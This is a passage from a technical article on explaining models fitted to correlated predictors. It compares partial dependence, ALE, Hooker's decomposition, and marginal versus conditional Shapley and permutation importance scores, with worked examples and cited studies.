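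Smaller leaves reduce the bias but make the slopes noisier, and an error at the left edge shifts the whole curve. If x₂ is almost a copy of x₁, cases with the same x₂ also have the same x₁, so there is nothing to compare and both curves come out flat. Parr and Wilson found that using the leaves of a random forest helps. Their version handles only numeric outcomes and can't show interactions.

### The best-fitting sum of curves

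In 2007 Hooker proposed finding the curves for all the predictors together. With two predictors, the analyst looks for the functions g₁ and g₂ that minimise

∫∫ [f(x₁, x₂) − g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)]² p(x₁, x₂) dx₁ dx₂

The weight p is the joint density of the data, so the model's predictions at unrealistic combinations of predictor values have almost no influence. With more than two predictors, g₂ becomes an unrestricted function of all the predictors except x₁. The curve for x₁ is g₁, centred to average zero.

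For a given g₂, the best g₁ is

g₁(x₁) = M(x₁) − average of g₂(x₂) among cases with that x₁

So g₁ is an M plot minus the part due to the other predictor. For f = x₂, the M plot is 0.9 × x₁. Here g₂ is x₂, which also averages 0.9 × x₁ among cases with a given x₁, so subtracting that average makes g₁ zero. For any additive model the method recovers the correct curves, as PD and ALE do.

When the model is f = x₁ × x₂, both of Hooker's curves have the form c × (x² − 1). The centred M plot is 0.9 × (x₁² − 1), and x₂² − 1 averages 0.81 × (x₁² − 1) among cases with a given x₁, so c = 0.9 − 0.81 × c and c = 0.9/1.81 = 0.497. The ALE curve has the same shape with a factor of 0.45. Together with the average prediction, Hooker's two curves account for 98.9% of the variance of the predictions, the most that any pair of curves can, compared with 98.0% for ALE. But Hooker's parabola shares a drawback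 with ALE's, because it changes with the correlation and describes no single case.

Interaction terms hold what the curves can't explain. Hooker's full decomposition has a term for every group of predictors, and each term must be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its predictors. For example, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ contains nothing that a curve for x₁ or x₂ alone could explain.

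A solution exists and is unique only under certain conditions. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, any part of the effect can be moved from g₁ to g₂ without changing their sum. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) gives a condition that rules this out. For any division of the predictors into two sets, the joint density must everywhere be at least some fixed fraction of the product of the two sets' densities. Data with impossible combinations fail this condition. The two normal predictors also fail it, because the ratio of the joint density to this product approaches zero in the empty corners. The calculation above still works for them, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

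### Solving for the curves in practice

The 2007 method is difficult to estimate. Hooker and Mentch explain that it needed an estimate of p, which is unlikely to be accurate with many predictors. It also has to estimate the function of all the remaining predictors, which is much more complicated than g₁ even though nobody wants to plot it.

The problem is easier with categories, as the four-cell tree from the second section shows. The interaction term has to average zero in each row and column. It does so if its value in each cell is a constant, here 1.125, divided by the cell's share of the cases, with the sign alternating between adjacent cells.

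| x₁ and x₂ | Share of cases | Prediction | Interaction term | Sum of the other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 20% | 10 | 5.625 | 4.375 |
| Low, high | 10% | −5 | −11.25 | 6.25 |
| High, low | 10% | −5 | −11.25 | 6.25 |
| High, high | 60% | 10 | 1.875 | 8.125 |

From low to high x₁, the last column rises by 1.9, the PD curve by 6 and the M plot by 2.9. But the last column accounts for only 6% of the variance of the predictions, so any curve for x₁ alone describes this tree poorly.

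Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, extends this idea to random forests and boosted trees. For each tree, the TreeHFD algorithm divides the predictor space into a grid, using all the values at which the tree splits each predictor. Every term of the decomposition is constant within a grid cell, so the algorithm can find the terms by least squares from a sample of cases, without estimating a smooth density. It then adds up the results across trees. Earlier work had solved the problem for tree models only when the distribution of the predictors was known. Terms that are exactly uncorrelated within each tree may be slightly correlated after the summation, but Bénard proves that this correlation is small if the density varies little within the grid cells.

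In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derived an explicit form of the solution for continuous predictors and any type of model. They build each single-predictor curve from polynomials divided by that predictor's density, and each interaction between two predictors from products of polynomials divided by the pair's joint density. When we average such a term over the data, the density cancels, as the shares do in the table. The analyst estimates the coefficients by least squares from predictions for real cases. A decomposition that stops at pairs needs densities for at most two predictors at a time.

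Ferrere and colleagues tested this on six public data sets with several types of model. Curves and pairwise interactions together accounted for 85% to 100% of the variance of the predictions. For a data set on superconductors with 81 predictors, the curves alone accounted for 86% to 89%. But a high share doesn't prove that each curve is right, because part of one predictor's effect can appear in the curve of another strongly correlated predictor with little change in the total. The theory also requires the predictors' density to stay above some positive minimum throughout a box-shaped region, so it doesn't cover data in which some combinations of values within that region are impossible. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave the study of its statistical accuracy to future work.

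### Additive surrogate models

A simpler option is to fit a separate curve for each of the remaining predictors instead of one function of them all. The analyst runs the model on the real cases and fits a *generalized additive model*, a sum of one-predictor curves, to the predictions. Hooker and Mentch recommend such surrogates as an alternative to PD plots. The method needs only standard regression software, with no density estimate, and its R² measures how much of the variation in the model's predictions the curves capture.

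With two predictors, the surrogate estimates the same curves as Hooker's method. It would also solve the pregnancy example. The data contain pregnant women, other women and men, and a sum of two effects can fit all three groups exactly. The estimated effect of pregnancy then depends only on the women, so the surrogate gives 40 pounds if the forest's predictions for them are accurate.

With three or more predictors, the simplification can attribute an effect to the wrong predictor. Suppose f = x₂ × x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are independent standard normal predictors, and x₁ closely follows their product in the data. No sum of a curve for x₂ and a curve for x₃ can reproduce the product, but a curve for x₁ can approximate it well. The surrogate would therefore show a strong effect of x₁, which the model doesn't use. Hooker's version allows any function of x₂ and x₃ together, so its curve for x₁ is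 flat. Adding pairwise interactions to the surrogate would fix the error in this example.

Analysts can also use an additive model from the start, which requires no approximation but may reduce accuracy. In experiments by Ferrere and colleagues, a neural additive model, which learns each curve with a small neural network, had a predictive score of 0.76 on California house prices, compared with 0.84 for XGBoost. On data on electrical grid stability, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary neural network.

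### Small steps from real cases

Some questions don't require a curve. A *forward marginal effect* is the change in the prediction when x₁ increases by a chosen step from its actual value and the other predictors stay fixed:

f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)

Every calculation starts at a real case, so the step size h determines how far it extrapolates. For the two normal predictors, the end points have an average D² of 2 + h²/0.19. This average is 2.05 for a step of 0.1 and 7.3 for a step of 1, compared with 2 for the real cases. The analyst should choose a step that is meaningful in practice and check that most end points are still close to the data.

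These effects resemble the differences in ALE, but the analyst doesn't accumulate them, so they can't show the shape of the relationship across the whole range. Their average can also mislead. For f = x₁ × x₂ and a step of 0.1, each effect is 0.1 × x₂, and the average is zero. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* suggests dividing the predictor space into regions where the effects are similar and reporting an average for each. Splitting at x₂ = 0 would give averages of about −0.08 and 0.08. Unlike conditional subgroups, these regions are based on the model's behaviour, so the method can also find interactions with predictors unrelated to x₁.

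### Moving correlated predictors together

If two predictors always rise and fall together, the effect of changing both at once may be more useful than the effect of changing either one alone. For the two normal predictors, raising x₁ alone by 1 increases the average D² from 2 to 7.3, but raising both by 1 increases it only to 3.1.

The joint effect is also easier to learn from the data. The three functions from the third section (x₁ + x₂, 2 × x₁ and 2 × x₂) fit cases on the line x₂ = x₁ equally well. The effect of x₁ alone differs among them, but raising both predictors by 1 adds 2 to the prediction in all three.

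*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) introduces a plot for larger groups of predictors. The plot summarises the group as a weighted sum of a few of its predictors and shows how the prediction changes with that sum. The groups the paper suggests include genetic data, repeated measurements over time, and the columns that encode a single categorical predictor.

The analyst has to choose the group, using subject knowledge or an algorithm. The plot can't show which member of the group matters, and effects of opposite sign may cancel, as in f = x₁ − x₂. If the group is correlated with predictors outside it, the same extrapolation problem arises between the group and those predictors.

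### Learned conditional samplers

Generative models can also produce realistic cases. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) trains random forests to distinguish real cases from artificial ones, and improves the artificial cases until the forest can no longer do so. The resulting sampler can draw new values of one predictor given the others. The user can adjust how strictly it conditions on the other predictors, from fully conditional to fully marginal. The paper uses the sampler to compute importance scores, but an analyst could also use it to draw effect curves.

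How the sampler is used matters more than how good it is. If it draws the other predictors given x₁ and the analyst averages the predictions, the result is an M plot, even with a perfect sampler. An M plot mixes the effect of x₁ with the effects of correlated predictors, a problem that *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns of in conditional methods. Molnar and colleagues point out that sampling in this direction is also harder, because the sampler must produce values for all the other predictors at once.

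A safer method is to sample x₁ from its distribution given the other predictors. The sampled values show how far x₁ can realistically move for each case, and the analyst can average the slopes of the ICE curves within that range. This avoids the mistake in the truncated ICE average but requires an accurate sampler. If the sampled range is too wide, the average again includes extrapolation, and nothing in the plot shows it.

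## Should an effect curve describe the model or the data?

For the model f = x₂ in the running case, the PD curve for x₁ is flat, while the M plot has a slope of 0.9. Both are correct, since changing x₁ alone changes no prediction, but the model makes higher predictions on average for cases with a high x₁. Researchers disagree about which of these facts an explanation should report. They have mostly argued over Shapley values and importance scores, which rest on the same two averages.

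### From effect curves to Shapley values

A *Shapley value* is a predictor's share of the credit for a single prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In a model, the predictors join one at a time, and each gets the change in the prediction when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With two predictors there are two orders, so

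Shapley value of x₁ = ½ × [v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½ × [f(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

Here v(x₁) is the prediction when only x₁ is known, and v(none) is the average prediction. A model can't run on x₁ alone, so the analyst must average over x₂. Using the marginal distribution of x₂ gives PD(x₁), and using its conditional distribution given x₁ gives M(x₁). With more predictors, the formula also needs averages for pairs and larger groups, but v for a single predictor is always PD or M.

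Marginal and conditional averages can credit the predictors very differently for the same prediction. For f = x₂, the average prediction is zero, and the prediction for the case (2, 1.8) is 1.8. With marginal averages, v(x₁) is zero, so x₂ is credited with the full 1.8. With conditional averages, v(x₁) is 1.8, because cases with an x₁ of 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8. Each predictor is then credited with 0.9, even though the model doesn't use x₁.

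### The case for marginal averages

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, had defined v with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right definition and that attempts to "improve" the approximation are a mistake.

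One argument for averaging over the marginal distribution starts from a distinction between the true features of a case and the numbers that someone enters into the program. The true features x₁ and x₂ may share a cause, or one may cause the other, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find out what the first input does, an analyst sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. This doesn't change the distribution of x₂, so the average should use the marginal distribution. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world.

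If an effect curve describes the model, it should show no effect for a predictor that f doesn't use. Marginal averages meet this requirement, but conditional averages violate it whenever the unused predictor is correlated with one that f uses.

Janzing and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on linear models. In one, they drew four of the 561 variables in a smartphone sensor dataset 1,000 times, each time fitting a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. They defined the correct credit for a predictor as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Across the runs, the marginal Shapley values were closer to this benchmark than the conditional ones. But the benchmark favours marginal values by construction, since it is exactly the height of the centred PD line. A linear model also applies the same formula to unrealistic inputs, so the experiment couldn't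 show the main weakness of marginal averages.

### The case for conditional averages

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) start from that weakness. They argue that a model's behaviour outside the region where the data lie, which they call the *data manifold*, is untrained and uncontrolled, so it shouldn't influence an explanation.

They propose a different test, that two models making the same predictions for all real cases should get the same explanation. Conditional averages pass because they use only predictions for realistic cases. Marginal averages can fail. In the earlier example, x₁ + x₂, 2 × x₁ and 2 × x₂ make the same predictions for cases on the line x₂ = x₁, but their PD curves differ.

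Frye and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but its conditional value was similar to the original's.

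Whether the adjusted network still depends on sex is a matter of what the auditor wants to know. Changing the entry for sex on an application probably wouldn't affect the network's decision, and the marginal value correctly shows this. But the network can still infer sex from other predictors, so men and women may get predictions as different as before. The conditional value reflects that, but it can't prove discrimination, because any model that uses working hours would also show a gap if men and women worked different hours.

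In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues compared explanations with a known truth. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 predictors. In 99% of the cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five predictors were readings of the opposite value. A model built to detect outliers identified these cases perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five predictors. With marginal averages, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Explanations based on conditional averages failed far less often.

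This happened because combining some predictors from one case with the rest from another often creates a new outlier, so the marginal calculation compared real outliers with artificial ones. This example is an unusually hard test for marginal averages, because the model is built solely to detect unrealistic combinations.

As with M plots, if the model is accurate, the conditional average v(x₁) is the average outcome among cases with that x₁. Frye and colleagues checked this link to the outcome with a survey of drug use. They fitted a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, then fitted 1,024 more, one for every subset of the questions. The average gain in accuracy from adding a question agreed with its conditional Shapley value in the original forest.

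The main practical obstacle to using conditional averages is estimating them, whereas a marginal average can be computed from just the data table and the model. Aas, Jullum and Løland had already developed ways to estimate conditional averages, but Frye and colleagues considered them unsuitable for complex data and trained neural networks instead.

### Two tests that conflict

No method can always pass both tests. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The models 2 × x₁ and 2 × x₂ then make the same predictions for all real cases, so a method must give both the same explanation to pass the data test. To pass the model test, it must assign zero effect to x₂ in the first model and to x₁ in the second. A method that passed both tests would therefore have to assign zero effect to both predictors in both models.

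*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a starker example, in which x₂ is again a copy of x₁, neither is related to the outcome, and the model is f = x₁ − x₂. The model predicts zero for every real case, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, which makes x₁ look important. The PD curve for x₁ has a slope of 1, and the M plot is flat.

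The ALE curve also has a slope of 1. Like PD, ALE measures the effect of moving x₁ without x₂, but it does so close to the data. Even a tiny step of this kind leaves the line on which all the cases lie. ALE therefore passes the model test but can fail the data test. The data can determine the local effects at a correlation of 0.9, because the cases scatter around the line, but not when one predictor is an exact copy of the other.

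Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the model or true to the data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. Gnasso, in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), likewise holds that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is always preferable. An engineer studying how a program reacts to a faulty sensor needs the model's response to one altered input, however unusual the resulting combination of inputs. A biologist looking for genes that carry information about a disease needs the relationships in the data and uses the model only to find them.

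Describing the data can also mean more than one thing. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with several biomarkers may ask whether one of them is associated with the disease at all, or whether it adds anything once the others are known. If the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise, then x₂ is strongly associated with the outcome but adds nothing once x₁ is known. According to Ewald and colleagues, no importance score can reveal more than one of these kinds of association at once.

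### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Janzing and colleagues' intervention changes a number in a computer. Many readers of a PD plot want to know something else, namely what would happen to the outcome if someone changed x₁ in the world. Causal inference has a formula for this:

average outcome if everyone had x₁ = ∫ (average outcome given x₁ and x₂) × p₂(x₂) dx₂

If the fitted model gives the true average outcome for every combination of predictors, the back-door adjustment formula that adjusts for the other predictors is the same as the PD formula. Zhao and Hastie discussed this match in *Causal interpretations of black-box models* (2019), and Janzing and colleagues gave the adjustment formula for the case where a hidden cause affects all the predictors.

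The formula holds if the other predictors satisfy the *back-door criterion*, which requires them to block every back-door path. A back-door path connects x₁ to the outcome through an arrow that points into x₁. For example, family background may affect both a person's education and their professional contacts, and contacts may affect income. People with more education then tend to earn more partly because of their contacts. Including contacts in the model blocks this path. The criterion also requires that x₁ does not affect any of the other predictors.

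That second requirement is easy to violate. Suppose x₁ is education and y is income. Using job level as x₂ violates the requirement because education leads to better jobs, whereas professional contacts would satisfy it if we assume education doesn't create them.

```
 x₂ = contacts              x₂ = job level

 Z ───→ x₂                  x₁ ───→ x₂
 │       │                  │        │
 ↓       ↓                  ↓        │
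 x₁ ───→ y                  y ←──────┘
```

In the left diagram, Z is family background. Both diagrams can produce the same data, such as two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome of x₁ + x₂. The fitted model and its PD and M curves would then be the same too. But the effect of education differs. On the left, an extra unit of x₁ doesn't change x₂, so the outcome rises by 1. On the right, it also raises x₂ by 0.9, so the outcome rises by 1.9.

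In the right diagram, the M plot's slope of 1.9 is the *total effect* of x₁, and the PD slope of 1 is its *direct effect*, which excludes any effect through x₂. The extra 0.9 made the M plot misleading as a picture of the model, but here it is a real consequence of changing x₁.

If the outcome is x₁ × x₂, the three curves separate completely.

| Diagram and question | Outcome x₁ + x₂ | Outcome x₁ × x₂ | Curve with this shape |
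|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts: effect of x₁ | x₁ | 0 | PD |
| Job level: total effect of x₁ | 1.9 × x₁ | 0.9 × x₁² | M plot |
| Job level: direct effect, added up over small steps | x₁ | 0.45 × x₁² | ALE |

In the last row, each small step in x₁ leaves x₂ at the value typical before the step. This gives the natural direct effect that Zhao related to ALE. PD gives a different direct effect, in which x₂ keeps its population distribution whatever the value of x₁. The two effects agree for the sum but not for the product.

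An analyst can't choose between the diagrams by looking at the data or the model. Zhu and Apley use scurvy to warn about unmeasured causes. Citrus fruit prevented scurvy in sailors, but boiled citrus juice did not, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents the disease. A model with citrus as its only predictor could have fit the original data perfectly and still have led to the wrong advice.

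### Extrapolation as a lack of overlap

The causal formula needs the average outcome for each x₁ paired with every x₂ that occurs in the population. Data can provide these averages only if cases with each such x₂ have some chance of having that x₁. Statisticians call this condition *overlap* or *positivity*, and it fails at the unrealistic combinations in a PD plot.

A calculation that uses only real cases makes the failure visible. Instead of running the model on altered cases, an analyst can take the real cases with an x₁ of 2 and reweight them so that their x₂ values match the whole population. Each case gets the weight

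w = p₂(x₂) / p(x₂ | x₁)

With a correlation of 0.9, a typical case with an x₂ of 1.8 gets a weight of 0.09, while a case with an x₂ of zero gets about 2,200. Most samples contain no cases like the second, but if one does appear, it dominates the average. For two normal predictors, the variance of the weights is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.71, so even a very large sample gives unstable results.

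The PD plot lacks the same information, but the curve doesn't show this. Where the reweighted average would be very unstable or have no cases to use, the fitted model still returns a prediction, so the curve looks as smooth there as anywhere else. A causal reading of PD therefore requires both that the back-door criterion holds and that the model extrapolates correctly.

Overlap doesn't matter for Janzing and colleagues' narrower question, because an analyst can run a model on any input and the output is a fact about the model. Frye and colleagues' objection is strongest when a reader takes the curve as information about the world, or about how the model treats the cases it will be used on. Those cases may change, however. Zhu and Apley point out that people may later control two predictors separately, which breaks a correlation found in the training data. The model is then used in regions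 that once seemed irrelevant, where its predictions may be poor.

### Importance scores that grow or shrink with correlation

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one predictor's column. Like PD, it uses the product distribution. The conditional version draws the predictor's new values from its distribution given the other predictors, which keeps the altered cases realistic.

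Hooker and Mentch compared the two versions in their ten-predictor simulation, in which x₁ to x₅ all have a coefficient of 1. With independent predictors, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the ten correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made them look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forests and networks, and often more important than even x₉, which had a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the predictors correctly, so shuffling doesn't distort the ranking when the model extrapolates well.

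The conditional version instead ranked x₁ and x₂ lower than their coefficients warranted, even in linear models. Hooker and Mentch got the same result when they removed a predictor and refitted the model, because the new model can get much of the same information from x₂ when x₁ is missing. They call this the *compensation effect*. For a linear model with two predictors, it multiplies the score by 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9.

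They saw the same disagreement in data on hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in a fitted forest, but low when they shuffled it and then refitted the forest. The refitted forest probably made up for the lost information by using "feeling temperature", which is also in the data.

Zhu and Apley derived formulas for several scores in linear models. The table gives the resulting scores for the running case, with the permutation scores halved to put all the scores on the same scale.

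| Score | x₁ in f = x₂ | x₂ in f = x₂ | x₁ in f = x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley (average square) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Conditional Shapley (average square) | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the M plot | 0.81 | 1 | 0.01 |

"Conditional" refers to two different operations. Conditional permutation varies x₁ given x₂, so it never credits a predictor the model doesn't use, but it can vary a correlated predictor only a little. An M plot averages over x₂ given x₁, so it can fully credit an unused predictor. Conditional Shapley values combine both operations, so they can credit an unused predictor and can vary a correlated one only a little.

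Hooker and Mentch nevertheless recommend conditional or refitted scores, because they consider extrapolation the more serious problem. Zhu and Apley consider shrinkage just as serious. They think a predictor's score in an additive model should depend only on its own term, whatever its correlations. This is reasonable if the score describes the formula. But if a hospital wants to drop an expensive test, the score should be low for a test that others can replace.

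### Path-based ALE scores

Zhu and Apley's path-based scores measure the same kind of effect as the marginal scores but stay close to the data. They also include interactions that would cancel out in an ordinary ALE curve.

The algorithm starts with the same bins and local effects as an ALE plot. It then links one case from every bin into a path and adds up the effects along it, so 50 cases per bin produce 50 curves. It shifts the curves to pass through zero at the same point, near the middle of the range, and the score is the variance of their pooled heights. Without interactions, the curves coincide and the score equals the variance of the ALE curve.

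The result depends on how the algorithm links the cases. The simplest rule joins the smallest local effect from each bin, then the second smallest, and so on. This works for smooth models, but in random forests and boosted trees the local effects contain random jumps. Sorting them puts all the low jumps on some paths and all the high ones on others, which inflates the score. Zhu and Apley therefore prefer *connected paths*, which link cases with similar values of the other predictors. To find these paths, a tree repeatedly splits the cases, each time using the same predictor in every bin, the one that makes the most difference to the local effects.

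They tested the scores on the design from Apley's neural network simulation, this time with 100 networks, each fitted to new data. The table gives the square roots of the scores, with standard deviations across networks in brackets.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Most lopsided network (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value for ALE and Shapley | 0.29 | 0.30 | |
| Connected-path ALE | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.20, 0.38 |
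| Marginal Shapley | 0.30 (0.07) | 0.33 (0.13) | 0.69, 0.01 |
| Marginal permutation | 0.47 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.20, 0.93 |

The correct values for permutation are 0.41 and 0.43, because its scale differs by a factor of √2. All three methods were roughly right when averaged across networks, but an analyst has only one network. In the worst case, the Shapley score for x₂ was almost zero, although the two predictors matter about equally.

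The second simulation had 10,000 cases and four predictors. x₁, x₂ and x₃ had effects of the same size, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₄ had no effect. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. x₁ and x₂ should therefore be equally important, and more important than x₃. A neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest all had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the best possible.

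| Predictor | Path ALE, network | Path ALE, forest | Permutation, network | Permutation, forest | Shapley, network | Shapley, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| x₂ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| x₃ | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| x₄ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The network extrapolated well, and all three scores ranked its predictors correctly. In the forest, the permutation score ranked x₃ above x₂, and the Shapley score ranked x₃ first. The path scores were almost the same for both models. The connected paths improved the forest's path score for x₃, which was 1.24 but would have been 1.77 under the first linking rule.

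Neither simulation included an interaction between correlated predictors, since x₁ and x₂ were independent in the second one. Grömping and others dispute ALE when such interactions are present. For f = x₁ × x₂ and normal predictors with correlation ρ, the path score for x₁ is 1 − ρ²/2. It falls from 1 for independent predictors to 0.6 at a correlation of 0.9, so correlation leaves the score unchanged only when the predictor doesn't interact.

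The path scores have a clearer advantage in speed. On a laptop, Zhu and Apley computed them in about three seconds or less per predictor, while permutation with 50 repetitions took 10 to 60 seconds and Shapley scores took 12 to 40 minutes.

### Conditional scores in 2026

Gnasso developed confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance. In one test, the model was 2 × x₁ + x₃, and an unused predictor, x₂, had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional scores were 2.72 for x₁ and 1.28 for x₂, compared with marginal scores of 4 and zero. The conditional score for x₂ was significant in all 60 simulated data sets of 500 cases, while the marginal score was significant in 5%, as expected for a predictor with no effect.

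Staying within the data didn't solve the problem of strong correlation. In a similar test with a correlation of 0.9, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 73% of the time for x₁ and 68% for x₂. Larger samples didn't help. Gnasso compares this to weak overlap in causal inference. When one predictor almost determines another, the conditional distribution is so narrow that small errors in estimating it matter a great deal.

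In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) calculate conditional importance for individual cases. Their method replaces x₁ with values that are plausible given the other predictors and averages the squared change in the prediction. For the model f = x₁ in the running case, the score is 0.33 for the typical case (2, 1.8) and 4.19 for the unusual case (2, 0), a difference that a single average over all cases would hide. Drawing the replacements from the marginal distribution would give 5 for both.

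Wang and colleagues stress that a low score means only that a predictor has little unique information, so they also calculate scores for groups of predictors. In a model of bike rentals, the joint daytime score for temperature, humidity and season was much higher than the sum of the three separate scores. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, each predictor has an average conditional score of 0.38, while the pair has a score of 7.6, ten times the sum of the separate scores.
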